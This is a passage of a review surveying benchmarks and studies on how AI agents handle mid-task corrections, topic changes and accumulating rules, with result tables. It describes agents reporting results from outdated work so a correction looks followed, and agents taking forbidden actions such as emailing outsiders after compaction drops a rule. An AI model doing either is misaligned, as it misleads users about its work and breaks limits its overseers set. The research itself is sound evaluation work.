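Zou and colleagues also delivered the message at 20%, 40% and 80% of the way through the task. Opus did worst with the earliest message, at 47%, and best with the latest, at 57%. Between the earliest and latest messages, DeepSeek-V3.1 fell from 30% to 24% and Sonnet from 47% to 42%. The researchers suggest that the largest models can repair a nearly finished run, while smaller ones keep relying on assumptions from the old request. The published timing results need some care because three of Haiku's rows are identical to DeepSeek's and one of Mistral's is identical to Qwen's.

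The Randyland task shows what a stale assumption can look like. In the failed run, the agent acknowledged the new starting point but left the old one in the map's "From" field, then reported travel times for the old route. In the successful run, it changed the field and recalculated the route before answering. A coding agent could fail in the same way by switching the login code to JWT tokens and then reporting test results from the earlier version that used sessions. The final message would look to the user as if the agent had followed the correction.

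In a further experiment, the starting request had several faults and the user sent up to three messages, each repairing part of it. Opus completed 5% of the tasks with no messages, 21% with one, 36% with two and 42% with three. Each message gave the agent more of the information it needed, so these gains don't show that interruptions themselves help. DeepSeek slipped from 21.2% to 20.6% with the third message, and Mistral reached only 14%.

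Opus completed 42% of the tasks when the full request took three messages to arrive and 52% to 55% when one message completed it. Haiku did about equally well in both cases. Correcting an agent piece by piece may lower some models' completion rates more than others', although the faults in the starting requests also differed between these experiments.

### Changing the problem while the model is reasoning

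A web agent in InterruptBench receives the message between two actions. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues inserted the message while the model was still thinking (*Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, 2026, first released in October 2025). Reasoning models write out long working before they answer. The researchers let a model solve each problem once, then cut its working off at points between 10% and 90% of its length. They added the new text at the cut and let the model continue.

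The problems came from three sets of math questions, ranging from grade-school to competition level, and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems. GPT-5 altered each problem and wrote an update that restored the original. The researchers checked every pair and kept more than 80% unchanged. In one coding problem, the altered version specifies a list of four numbers and a function named maxGoodNumbers. The update changes the length to three and the name to maxGoodNumber. If the model doesn't apply the update, the grader cannot call its function. Updates to coding problems could also supply sample tests and input limits missing from the altered version.

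The main tests used Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral Small 1.2, all fairly small models with downloadable weights. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the update came late in the reasoning. Without the update, the models almost never produced the original answer, which shows they were not simply recalling answers to familiar problems.

Wu and colleagues attribute roughly 80% of the errors after updates, measured at the 30% point, to self-doubt, in which the model registers the update but treats it as possibly wrong and continues with the old problem. In one example, a jury scores bands from 0 to y, and the update changes the lowest score to 1. The model alternates between the two versions, citing the original minimum of 0 as a reason to doubt the change. Self-doubt was more common in math than in coding, and GPT-OSS showed little of it. GPT-5 did the labeling, and its labels matched the researchers'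 on 88% of a sample of 50.

Adding a few sentences in the model's own voice often prevented self-doubt, in which the model visibly doubts an update and ignores it. The sentences stated that the update came from the user and that the model had verified this. They eliminated self-doubt on the two easier math sets and reduced it on competition math and coding, where Qwen3 remained vulnerable. With this guidance, GPT-OSS kept its accuracy on coding problems no matter when the update arrived, and its total reasoning was at most 110% as long as it was without an update. Restarting after an update at the 90% point would have brought the total to about 190%, so the model must have reused much of its earlier working.

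Wu and colleagues also tried ending the model's reasoning and adding the update as a new user message, which is closer to what Codex and Copilot do. This worked better than inserting the bare update into the reasoning, but slightly worse than inserting it there with the guidance. The largest drops in the study therefore come from a delivery method that coding products generally don't use.

The researchers name two other failures, which follow messages about time that don't change the task. In reasoning leakage, a model that has to stop thinking continues reasoning inside its answer, sometimes in code comments, which can make the answer ten times longer. In panic, a model asked to hurry abandons its reasoning almost at once, and accuracy on hard problems falls by up to 30%. GPT-OSS-120B panicked in 52.8% of cases, and the smaller 20B version in 30.7%. A user who tells a coding agent to "wrap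 this up quickly" could similarly cause it to skip checks it would otherwise have made.

The larger GPT-OSS model also showed self-doubt, as did models from the DeepSeek-R1 and Nemotron families. Wu and colleagues could not run the same test on closed models because their providers do not let outsiders edit the reasoning. Instead, they turned off GPT-5.4 Mini's internal reasoning and had it write out its reasoning as ordinary text. All three failures appeared, but the model performed far worse than normal. OpenAI's mid-turn steering now allows a test on GPT-6 models that is closer to the original, though not identical.

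The models had no files or tools in these experiments, so their mistakes could affect only the text they wrote. Each problem had one interruption, which was always correct and necessary. Experiments such as *Switch-SWE* that test coding agents in real projects have mostly delivered new requests between turns.

### Revisions tied to the stage of the work

When a message arrives 60% of the way through a run, one agent may still be searching while another is comparing its results. *DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead sends each message when the agent reaches a milestone, a stage that any successful run must pass through. For a flight search, this could be the point where the agent has seen the results of its first search. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) sends the correction when the agent first relies on the outdated information.

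Milestones in DynaRev came 57% of the way through a task on average, close to InterruptBench's default, but with a standard deviation of 28.5 percentage points. On a typical task, the earliest and latest agents reached the milestone 36 percentage points apart. A language model decides when an agent has reached a milestone. Two people checked 30 of these decisions, and one judged 90% of them correctly timed while the other judged 77%.

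The benchmark has 181 tasks on websites, with an average of about seven requirements and two follow-up messages. The messages are of three kinds. An additive revision introduces a requirement, such as nonstop flights only. An unconditional override replaces one, for example when a user who wanted a daytime flight now wants an overnight one. A conditional override depends on what the agent finds, so the agent has to check a condition before it knows what the task is. One example is "If daytime flights cost more than $150 extra, overnight flights are acceptable." In the running example, the user might tell the agent to use JWT tokens only if the project's login library supports them.

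Zhang and colleagues tested five models from 2026, which makes theirs the best evidence of the three studies on newer systems.

| Model | Average share of requirements met | Tasks with every requirement met | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.5% | 42.5% | 33.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 69.8% | 43.1% | 43.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68.1% | 36.5% | 43.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 60.4% | 39.2% | 50.9 |
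| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59.8% | 28.2% | 24.9 |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also helped build the tasks, decided when agents had reached milestones, and graded the results. It leads Gemini by only 0.6 points on fully completed tasks, so a slight bias toward its own way of working could have changed their order.

Whether conditional overrides were the hardest kind of revision varied by model and task source. On the simpler of the two sources, four of the five models did worse on another kind. On the harder source, three models scored lowest on conditional tasks, with Qwen meeting 27.5% of the requirements, but there were only 12 conditional tasks. In one failed run, the agent worked out that the condition now allowed a cheaper option but chose the more expensive one.

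The study also examined whether an agent's next three actions after a message fitted the new request. They did in 67% to 69% of cases, depending on the model. This was only a modest sign of eventual success. Claude met 68% of a message's requirements when its next three actions fitted the request and 63% when they did not. A user who watches only the first few steps could therefore fail to notice that the agent later drops a correction.

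Agents were also less likely to meet requirements that came in later messages. Claude met 71% of the requirements in the initial request but 40% of those in the fourth follow-up and beyond, while Gemini fell only from 74% to 69%. Forgetting may explain only part of the drop, because tasks with more follow-ups are harder, and a requirement counts as unmet if the agent runs out of steps before the message arrives.

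### The cost of interruptions and restarts

Unlike InterruptBench, DynaRev compares giving a model new requirements during the work with giving it all of them at the start. Zhang and colleagues made this comparison on 30 tasks with only additive revisions. Of the 150 pairs of runs, 48 scored higher when the requirements arrived during the work, 42 scored lower and 60 scored the same. The average effect of interruption was thus close to zero, but the effect varied by model. When interrupted, Claude Opus 5.5 did worse on 14 tasks and better on 5, while Qwen did worse on 3 and better on 11. Receiving a task in stages can help an agent work through it, but it can also cause rework and use up the step limit.

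Another experiment forced the agent to restart, which helps to measure part of the harm caused by a false switch. The researchers ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on a subset of the tasks and changed what the agent kept each time a message arrived. They could combine all the instructions so far into one, clear the record of earlier actions, or also reset the browser. Every version had the same 100-step limit.

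| What happens when a message arrives | Share of requirements met | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| The agent continues as normal | 64.7% | 50.3 |
| Instructions combined | 71.8% | 44.9 |
| Record cleared | 64.8% | 53.6 |
| Record cleared, instructions combined | 66.3% | 52.8 |
| Record cleared, browser reset | 58.6% | 59.7 |
| Record cleared, browser reset, instructions combined | 52.5% | 61.5 |

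Resetting the browser lowered the score by 6 to 12 points compared with continuing as normal, and added about ten steps. Clearing only the record barely changed the score, so the agent was relying more on the open page than on its memory of how it got there. Combining the instructions and carrying on worked best. This supports the idea behind Yang's list of active requirements, that a model works better from one current statement of the task than from a series of amendments.

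A real false switch would probably set an agent back more than these restarts did. The restarted agent lost its place in the task but still had every requirement, whereas an agent that makes a false switch can lose the original requirements too. Edits to eleven pages also take longer to recreate than a flight search. The researchers imposed these restarts, though, so the results do not show how often an agent would restart by itself.

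### Does any message start a new task?

None of the three studies includes a message like "write the release notes". In InterruptBench and in Wu and colleagues' experiments, the message always restores the original task. In DynaRev, a message can override preferences, such as price or color, but not the main thing the user is looking for. So none of the studies would penalize an agent that treats every message as an update.

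*SteerSearch* (Thakur, Liao and colleagues, 2026) replaces a search agent's question while it works. For example, the agent might have found that Louis Dunbar played for the Harlem Globetrotters when the user asks how many countries the team has played in. Only the answer to the latest question counts. Models trained on fixed questions often retrieved the right evidence for the new question but then answered an earlier one, a failure the paper calls answer-target anchoring.

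Training on interrupted searches raised the average accuracy of two small models, Qwen2.5-3B from 11.1% to 31.3% and Qwen3-4B from 36.6% to 44.6%. Without this training, Qwen3-4B did no better when it saw all the questions at the start (34.3%), so much of the difficulty came from the chain of linked questions. Each new question builds on the previous one, so the agent must keep its evidence but can forget the old question. An agent that habitually drops earlier requests would therefore not score lower on this test for doing so.

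Of these tests, only *Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) both adds separate work and requires the agent to finish what it had started. It studied five commercial voice agents that run tools while talking to a user. The user makes five requests, then adds a sixth while the tools are running. In other versions, the user withdraws a request, asks to hear one result first, or interrupts with a question.

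| Test | What the message does | Habit that the test does not penalize |
|---|---|---|
| InterruptBench | Completes or corrects the request | Treating every message as an update |
| Wu and colleagues | Corrects the problem | Treating every message as an update |
| DynaRev | Adds or replaces preferences | Treating every message as an update |
| SteerSearch | Replaces the question with a related one | Dropping every earlier request |
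| Joi-Bench-Task | Adds, withdraws or reorders requests, or asks a question | Keeping all requests in one list |

On average, the agents reported all five results in 80% of conversations without a sixth request, and all six in 59% of conversations with one. The new request itself was seldom the problem, since each agent reported the sixth result in 75% to 100% of conversations. Having one more result to report explains little of the drop. If every result were equally likely to go missing, going from five to six would lower 80% to about 76%. The agents were therefore losing earlier work when new work arrived, which resembles a false switch.

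GPT Live 1.0 had the largest drop, from 90% to 55%. It also handled withdrawals worst, leaving out the unwanted result in only 40% of conversations, compared with 85% to 95% for the others. Each agent had only 20 conversations of each kind, so small differences between them mean little.

The test still cannot detect the kind of false merge that matters in code. Each request has its own tool and spoken result, so two tasks never share a product, such as a commit, where they could get mixed.

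In its test of side questions, the user interrupted a spoken report with a question. Every agent answered, but on average they returned to the report only 49% of the time, compared with 74% after a simple request to pause. They were instructed to resume in both cases. After a question, the rate ranged from 90% for GPT Live 1.0 to 0% for GPT Realtime 2. *IHBench* (Salimi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that recovery in voice agents depended strongly on the type of interruption, and that closed models recovered more consistently than open ones.

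A coding agent that answers a side question and then ends its turn early would be making the same mistake. But speech adds a complication that typed messages do not, because the software for most of these voice agents discards unplayed audio when the user interrupts. A model that treats all its audio as heard will then skip the rest of the report. Some of the missing results may therefore come from how the software tracks playback rather than how the model handles the question.

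## Experiments on noticing a new subject and keeping earlier requirements

Studies of ordinary conversations give better evidence than interruption experiments about what happens when the user changes the subject, but the model in these studies finishes each reply before the next message arrives.

Some of these studies' findings should apply to mid-task messages, because a steered message and a message sent between turns both reach the model as one more entry in a long prompt. A model that mistakes follow-ups for new subjects in a chat will probably do the same during a refactoring, and if it forgets a rule after thirty messages, it is no less likely to forget it during a long turn. The studies are a weaker guide to the resulting harm, since a chat model that wrongly drops the old subject has already finished its last reply, whereas a coding agent may leave five pages unconverted. Mid-turn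 messages also appear among tool results, which none of these studies tests. Their error rates are therefore more useful for comparing mistakes and remedies than for predicting how often a deployed agent will fail.

### Telling a new subject from a follow-up

In *Beyond Continuity*, Sinha, Steck and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten models notice a change of subject. They joined the start of one conversation to the start of another, so they knew exactly where the subject changed. The first message from the second conversation is a pivot, and every other message is a refinement (a follow-up). The conversations came from TopiOCQA, a set of questions and answers about Wikipedia topics, and MSC, a set of chats between people playing invented personas.

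For each user message, the model had to write a short answer, label the message as a pivot or a refinement, and list the earlier messages relevant to it. The correct list for a pivot is empty. Missing a pivot resembles a false merge, and labelling a refinement as a pivot resembles a false switch.

The researchers report an F1 score for each label:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

For pivots, TP is the number of pivots the model labelled correctly, FP the number of refinements it called pivots, and FN the number of pivots it missed. The F1 score combines the two kinds of mistake, but we can count each kind separately from the two F1 scores and the number of messages, because each conversation has one pivot. On the persona chats, GPT-4o scored 0.618 for pivots and 0.889 for refinements over 2,340 messages. Those scores imply about 326 correct pivots, 1,612 correct refinements and 402 errors. Since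 there were 330 pivots, GPT-4o missed about 4 of them and called about 398 of the 2,010 refinements pivots.

The same calculation for other models gives these approximate rates on the persona chats. The last column comes directly from the paper.

| Model | Follow-ups called a new subject | New subjects missed | New subjects where the model kept old messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2% | 30% | 31% |
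| GPT-4o mini | 6% | 8% | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13% | 2% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 52% | 95% |

GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely missed a new subject but often mislabelled follow-ups as new subjects, while o3 and Llama often missed new subjects but rarely mislabelled follow-ups. The strongest models did better on the Wikipedia questions. On those, o3 mislabelled fewer than 1% of follow-ups and missed at most about 5% of new subjects, though GPT-4o still mislabelled 11% of follow-ups. The paper describes Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, as missing new subjects, but the model's scores imply the opposite error, with about 42% of follow-ups labelled as new subjects.

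In another version of the test, the pivot began with a phrase such as "switching gears" or "on a different note". On the persona chats, this cut the share of new subjects missed from about 30% to 13% for o3 and from 52% to 17% for Llama. It made little difference for GPT-4o, which still mislabelled about 19% of follow-ups. A user who writes "separately, write the release notes" may therefore prevent some false merges, but the researchers did not test phrases that mark a message as part of the same task.

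Sinha and colleagues also report that models are worse at detecting pivots that come later in a conversation, testing pivots as late as the twentieth user message. Part of this decline comes from how the F1 score is calculated. Suppose each conversation has one pivot, and a model catches every pivot but mislabels 10% of follow-ups as pivots. With 5 follow-ups per conversation, its score is 2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8. With 20, it is 2/(2 + 2) = 0.5, even though the model judges each message just as well. They also found that GPT-4o caught a smaller share of late pivots, so some of the decline is probably real.

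Each reply contained an answer, but the researchers did not grade it, so the study doesn't show how a wrong label affects the answer. They point out that a model can label a message correctly and answer it badly, or label it wrongly and answer it well. GPT-4o mini's labels often conflicted with the rest of its behavior. It noticed about 92% of the new subjects in the persona chats, yet it listed old messages as relevant every time the subject changed.

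A subject also differs from a task. "Write the release notes" shares a subject with the refactoring but is separate work, while "also fix the tests" may sound like a new subject although it is part of the refactoring. The researchers joined unrelated conversations, and they acknowledge that their two labels don't fit a request with a new purpose about the same thing. Mid-task messages to a coding agent are often like this, so they may be harder to classify than the messages in this test. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, though, and newer ones may do better.

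### Requirements all at once or in stages

*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on FeatureLoop, a benchmark of 61 tasks that use real code from 34 projects. In one task, which uses the drawing program Excalidraw, the user first asks for a menu that adds connected shapes. Later requests ask for connectors that follow a dragged shape, a way to convert one shape into another, and blur effects. Everything requested earlier must keep working.

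Each of twelve models attempted every task in three ways, all using Claude Code as the harness:

- The opening request contained all the requirements, and the agent had one session to meet them.
- The requirements arrived in stages, and the agent kept its code and conversation between them.
- The requirements arrived in stages, and after each one the agent could also receive up to two reports of things that did not work.

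In the third condition, a separate model played the user and described plainly what had gone wrong when checks failed. The share of tasks that met all requirements at the end was as follows.

| Condition | All twelve models | GPT-6 Astra | Grok 4.6 | Hy3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 40.3% | 59.0% | 27.9% | 21.3% |
| In stages | 51.6% | 68.9% | 37.7% | 32.8% |
| In stages, with fault reports | 64.1% | 72.1% | 63.9% | 36.1% |

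Staged requests did not hurt the agents in FeatureLoop and may have helped them. Zhang, Cao and colleagues, by contrast, found that models wrote fewer correct solutions when the task emerged from a changing conversation. In FeatureLoop, requirements only accumulate, so the agent never has to work out which ones a later message has cancelled, and it has working code from the previous stage to build on.

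Staging also gave the agents more attempts. With fault reports, an agent responded about 5.6 times per task on average (to the opening request, 2.27 later requests and 2.35 reports), compared with once when it received everything at the start. Adding the reports also raised token use by 47.2%. An agent that received the full list and then several reminders to check its work might have improved too, so the results don't show that splitting up the requirements helped.

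Agents often failed to fix their work even after fault reports. Of 733 stages that an agent got wrong at first, only 113 (15.4%) passed completely within two reports. When an agent repaired one requirement, another stated requirement was still unmet 20.9% of the time. The next request arrived anyway, so agents sometimes started new work with old work unfinished, much as they do after a mid-turn message. But these agents had ended their turn and presumably thought they were done.

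Agents also broke 11.4% of the previously passing requirements that the researchers could recheck later. If such failures were independent, an agent with four working requirements would break at least one 1 − 0.886⁴ = 38% of the time. They are probably not independent, because one faulty build can break everything, but the figure suggests why long sessions need repeated checks of old requirements.

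Agents can fail in this way without forgetting anything. In 75.3% of failed runs, the agent either didn't test something relevant that the user would do or tested a substitute, such as an internal function that the live program didn't use. For example, an agent can remember that all eleven pages must work, but break the first while converting the last and not notice because it doesn't open the first page to check.

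About a fifth of the later requests (32 of 147) add a capability that shares little with the previous request except the project. One task, for example, combines checks on server modules with a helper that formats durations. These requests are closer to new tasks than those in most benchmarks. But Feng and colleagues check all the code together at the end, so mixing the two pieces of work doesn't lower an agent's score. The benchmark therefore gives evidence about lost or broken requirements and some evidence about false switches, but it cannot detect false merges.

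### A money rule and an unrelated request

An agent may also drop an older rule while correctly handling a new request. Sato (2026), in *Repair as Representational Work*, collected public accounts of this from people building software with AI. In four of thirteen coding cases, something reverted after the user had corrected it. One user had told the tool to store currency as whole numbers, but the tool dropped the rule when it regenerated the code. He understood little of the code but noticed the mistake because fractional amounts appeared in the program.

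Two of the users blamed such losses on the tool rewriting their code. Sato tested whether rewriting alone is enough to lose a rule, using ordinary chat sessions with Claude Sonnet 5 and ChatGPT 5.5. Each trial had four messages:

1. The user asks for a small shopping-cart module.
2. The user requires all money to be stored and computed as whole units, such as cents, and forbids the usual decimal types.
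3. The user asks for a function that returns the three most expensive items.
4. The user asks for the full code.

Sato could judge fifteen of the twenty trials, and the model kept to the rule in all fifteen. In seven of these, it had rewritten the whole module to add the function. In ten more trials, the third message was instead a request to restructure the module, and the model kept to the rule in all eight that Sato could judge.

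Small samples can miss rare failures. With no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This limit is 18% for the fifteen trials and 31% for the eight, so a model that stopped following the rule in 10% of attempts could have produced these results.

The test also favored the models. The module was only 40 to 100 lines long, and one message separated the rule from the request for the full code. Once the model had applied the rule, the code showed that money was in cents, so the model could keep following the rule without looking back at the instruction. An instruction like "Use JWT tokens" would leave similar evidence in the files, but an agent that forgot "Leave the login page alone" would find nothing in the code to remind it.

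### Rules that accumulate or change over fifty messages

Models do lose earlier requirements when the conversation is much longer. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,400 conversations in which a user sends fifty requests and sets rules for the replies, such as "Don't use any pronouns." They took the rules from real chats and varied how the user introduced them. A reply counts as correct only if a language model judges that it follows every rule in force at that point.

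| How the rules arrive | Average fall in accuracy, first reply to last | Fall for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One at the start | 26% | Up to 12% |
| Three at the start | 38% | 25% |
| One at the start, two more later | 63% | 40% |
| Random additions and replacements | 27% | Up to 12% |

The averages cover eleven models, of which Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did best overall. The 63% fall overstates the effect of adding rules gradually, because those conversations start with one rule and end with three. A model that follows each rule in 85% of replies, independently of the others, would follow all three in only 61%. A better comparison is between conversations that have three rules in force at the same point, and accuracy was still lower when the user had added the rules one by one than when the user had given all three at the start. A user who adds requirements during a long task may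 see the same effect, and might do better to restate the full list than to send only the new requirement.

When the user replaced a rule, accuracy returned to about its level at the start of the conversation, then fell faster than it had after the original rule. These models usually followed a new rule when it arrived but stopped following it later, which is one form of ignored update. However, the test checks only the rules in force, so it can miss a reply that follows both the new rule and the old one.

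SEQUOR, by Canaverde and colleagues, and the pivot test, by Sinha and colleagues, reward nearly opposite behavior. In SEQUOR, the user keeps asking new questions, and the model must follow the earlier rules through all of them. In the pivot test, a model should carry nothing over to a new subject, so one that cleared everything whenever the subject changed would score perfectly on that test's context measure and badly on SEQUOR. A coding agent needs to keep some instructions and drop others, since "leave the login page alone" might apply only to the refactoring, while "run the tests before every commit" probably applies to the next task as well.

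### Writing out the requirements that still apply

Yang trained models to list the user's instructions and the status of each, which raised their scores on five public benchmarks. The average gain for the open Qwen3 models was 6.4 points for the 4-billion-parameter model, 10.3 for the 8-billion and 12.7 for the 32-billion.

On SEQUOR, one of those benchmarks, training raised the share of replies in which the 32-billion-parameter model followed every rule from 55.8% to 77.3%. The improvement was clearest late in the conversation. Over thirty turns, the scores of the three original models fell by 17.5, 15.9 and 32.5 points, in order of size, while those of the trained models fell by 2.5, 3.0 and 3.0.

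These curves come from the conversations in which the user gives three rules at the start and never changes them. They are good evidence that the trained models forget less, but they don't show whether the models can tell which instructions a new message has cancelled. The models may still have learned to do this, because Yang's training conversations included cancelled and replaced instructions.

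It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the list. Training included selected example answers and rewards for following instructions and avoiding repetition. The 32-billion-parameter model improved by 8.6 points on tests with a single request, where there is no history to track, and by 14.7 on tests with several turns. The 6.1-point difference is a rough indication of what better tracking might contribute, but the tests also differ in other ways.

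A list may help much less if the model has not had such training. When Varshney and Yadav gave their untrained Llama model a correct list of active rules, it did not follow fewer withdrawn rules. In DynaRev, however, combining the user's instructions did help DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a far stronger model. The value of a list therefore seems to depend on the model.

### Rules lost in compaction

A model can't follow a rule that compaction has removed from its prompt. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured how often agents break such rules after they are removed.

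In each test, the agent receives a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company. It does several harmless tasks, and then the harness summarizes the conversation. Finally, the user asks for something the rule forbids, such as sending a contract to an outside lawyer, and a program checks the agent's tool call. The tests cover nine rules and seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini.

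| What the agent had in its prompt | How often it took the forbidden action |
|---|---|
| No rule at any point | 47% |
| The full conversation, including the rule | 0% |
| A summary of the conversation | 30% |
| A summary, with the rule added back word for word | 0% |

The agents never broke the rule when the summary had kept it. When the summary had dropped it, they broke it 38% of the time, which is not far from the 47% for agents that had never received a rule. (The 38% figure includes some runs with text meant to push the rule out of the summary.)

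Two further experiments suggest that the summary, not the length of the conversation, causes the model to break rules. GLM-5.1 never broke a rule that was in its context, even in a long conversation that the harness had not compacted. With a summary that omitted the rule, it broke the rule 60% of the time, and restoring the rule to the same summary reduced this to zero. The model that wrote the summary also mattered more than the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of runs with its own summaries and 53% with DeepSeek's. Switching to a coding model that follows rules more reliably may therefore help little if another model still writes summaries that omit them.

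When Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%. Losses also built up over repeated compactions, and violations reached 78% after four. Rules specific to one organization, such as a spending limit, were most at risk. Compaction raised violations of those rules by 50 points, but by only 6 points for general safety norms such as not deleting production data, which models often respect without being told. An instruction like "Leave the login page alone" is also at high risk, because no model would follow it by default.

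In Chen's remedy, the harness keeps each rule in a protected list, outside the part of the conversation it summarizes, and copies the rule back after every compaction. This takes about 47 tokens. Agents with the protected rule also completed 99% of permitted actions, such as emailing a colleague, compared with 90% when they had the full conversation. The list works only for rules the harness can identify and quote, so it might miss a preference the user never stated outright.

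In these tests, each agent had one rule to remember and one chance to break it, which is simpler than real coding work. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined compaction in SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions. After compaction, agents violated 7 of 24 requirements that the summary had dropped (29%) and 26 of 137 that it had kept (19%). The difference is in the same direction as Chen's but could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28). Another 24 dropped requirements never came up again, so losing them did no visible harm.

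Even when a requirement was still in the summary, agents violated it 19% of the time, so a protected list of requirements may not be enough to fix the problem. For Claude Opus 4.6, most violations happened before the first compaction, so the summary could not have caused them. Agents followed instructions not to touch something fairly well. They violated none of the six that summaries had dropped and one of the nineteen that summaries had kept, though six cases are too few to show that such instructions can be dropped safely.

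### Does tracking prevent false switches?

Chen tested a list that the harness maintains outside the conversation, while Yang trained models to write one in their reasoning. Both methods reduced forgetting. Neither study measured how often the agent mistakes an update for a new task, so we can only infer any effect on that mistake from how the lists work.

A list could help an agent recover from a false switch. Suppose an agent has converted six pages when it receives "also fix the tests" and turns to the test files. If the harness keeps "convert all eleven pages" in the prompt, the agent may notice the remaining five and convert them before it ends its turn. It would still have interrupted its work, but the user would get a finished site. The list would have to record unfinished work as well as rules. Chen's list holds only prohibitions and limits, so an agent could abandon the refactoring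 without breaking any of them.

Even with a list, the harness or model must first decide whether a message updates the current task or starts a new one. If it wrongly classifies "also fix the tests" as a new task, it may remove the refactoring from the list, and the agent then loses the reminder that could have brought it back to that work. If it never removes anything, the refactoring's requirements carry over to the release notes, which makes a false merge more likely. A protected list could also cause an ignored update by keeping a rule the user has withdrawn. The user never lifts the rule in Chen's main tests, so they don't show whether the harness would stop copying back "do not edit the login page" after the user withdrew it.

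Sato proposes, but does not test, a list of requirements that the user controls. A requirement would go on the list, along with a way to check it, only after the user had confirmed that the software meets it. The system would then report violations in terms of what the user can see. This could have caught the lost currency rule, but it would not protect the five unconverted pages, because the user can't confirm work that the agent hasn't done yet.

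Sinha and colleagues suggest running a small classifier on each message first and withholding all earlier messages when it detects a new subject. This would stop GPT-4o mini from carrying old messages into new subjects, but it would make false switches worse whenever the classifier mistook a follow-up for a new subject. On the Wikipedia questions, nearly half of the messages that GPT-4o labelled as new subjects were follow-ups. A coding agent that acted on those labels would lose track of its unfinished work each time, so a harness would do better to set the old requirements aside where the agent can still find them.

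## What records of real coding sessions show

Logs of real sessions can show how often users correct or stop a coding agent, which bug reports and staged interruptions can't. Researchers have labeled tens of thousands of sessions for whether the user objected to something, and sometimes why, but no published label marks whether a message changed the current task or started another. The resulting figures include all kinds of objections, and misread messages cause only some of them.

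### Pushback and interruptions in SWE-chat

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects sessions from developers who use Entire.io and chose to publish their sessions. Entire.io is a tool that saves an agent's logs alongside the code. The first release, in April 2026, had about 6,000 sessions. The September release has almost 18,000, from 589 users and more than 700 public repositories. The researchers calculated these rates from the Claude Code sessions, which make up about 69% of the data.

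| Event | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| The user pushes back after the turn | 45.7% |
| The user interrupts the turn | 4.5% |
| Either of these | 50.2% |
| Claude Code stops to ask for clarification | About 3% |

The interruption rate ranged from 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the final code the agent had written.

Users pushed back after a turn about ten times as often as they interrupted one, partly because most turns were short. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds, leaving little time to notice a mistake and type a correction. But one turn in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more, and turns that followed a request to write code averaged 6.3 minutes. Most chances to interrupt come during this minority of long turns, so the average interruption rate of 4.5% probably understates how often users interrupt long work.

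Some interruptions come before there is much work to lose. Claude Code has a tool that ends its planning stage, and this was the last tool call in 14.7% of interrupted turns, although it made up only 0.1% of all tool calls. If a user writes "use JWT tokens instead" at that point, the agent can't abandon half-converted pages in a false switch, because it hasn't converted any. Other interruptions don't change the task. In one session, the user asked for an update to a README file, but the agent began installing software, so the user stopped it and repeated the request word for word.

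The 45.7% figure depends on what counts as pushback. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read the conversation up to each message and labeled the message as a correction, a rejection, a failure report or no pushback. A correction can be a simple change of mind, such as "on second thought, skip the tests", so a message can count as pushback even if the agent did exactly what the user asked. The "no pushback" label covers questions, new tasks and additions such as "Good, also add unit tests", so it does not separate updates to the current task from new tasks.

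People applied these labels more consistently than the model did. Two annotators agreed on whether a message was pushback in 94% of cases, and on its exact label in 89%. On 100 messages with agreed labels, the model correctly identified whether a message was pushback 79% of the time and chose the exact label 67% of the time. If all its errors about pushback went in one direction, the true pushback rate could be as low as 25% or as high as 67%. Errors in both directions would partly cancel out, so the real uncertainty is probably smaller. Baumann and colleagues did not use a slightly more accurate model because of its cost, and they warn readers not to take the labels at face value.

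The scheme also has no label for a message that joins a running turn without stopping it, as messages to Claude Code often do. Some messages may have arrived this way, both among those counted as pushback and among the rest, but the published rates don't separate them.

A second set of labels describes whole sessions. A model labeled the user a "mind changer", someone who redirects the goal partway through, in 4.6% of the sessions where the agent wrote almost all the final code and in 8.0% of the rest. This suggests changes of goal are much rarer than corrections. However, the label covers both users who reverse an earlier instruction and users who move to an unrelated goal, and the model matched the human label only 69% of the time.

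### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's study of how people use its agents, by McCain and colleagues, found that Claude Code stopped for clarification more often than people interrupted it. *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a summary of the study, gives the ratio as two to one. In SWE-chat, by contrast, people interrupted Claude Code about one and a half times as often as it asked them a question.

Baumann and colleagues found the low rate of questions surprising. The rate may partly reflect how they counted, because their example of a clarification is a call to a special question tool. An agent that ends its reply with "Do you want sessions or tokens?" might not count. The rate also depends on the mix of work. In SWE-chat, agents asked questions in 6.8% of turns that followed a request to write code, but in 2.7% of those that followed a request to explain or test it. A sample with more requests to write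 code would contain more questions even if the agent behaved the same way.

Anthropic also reports that from August to December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session among its internal users fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while success on these users' hardest tasks doubled (text reproduced in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice*, 2026). Anthropic concludes that users were giving Claude more autonomy and getting better results. Users may have intervened less because the agent was more reliable, or because they were watching less closely.

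SWE-chat shows no similar decline, with rates of pushback, interruption and clarification fairly stable from January to September 2026. Both findings can be right because Anthropic counts interventions per session and SWE-chat counts them per turn. If an agent finishes in one turn what used to take three, the user has fewer chances to correct it in a session, even if they still object to half of all turns.

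### Seven kinds of misalignment

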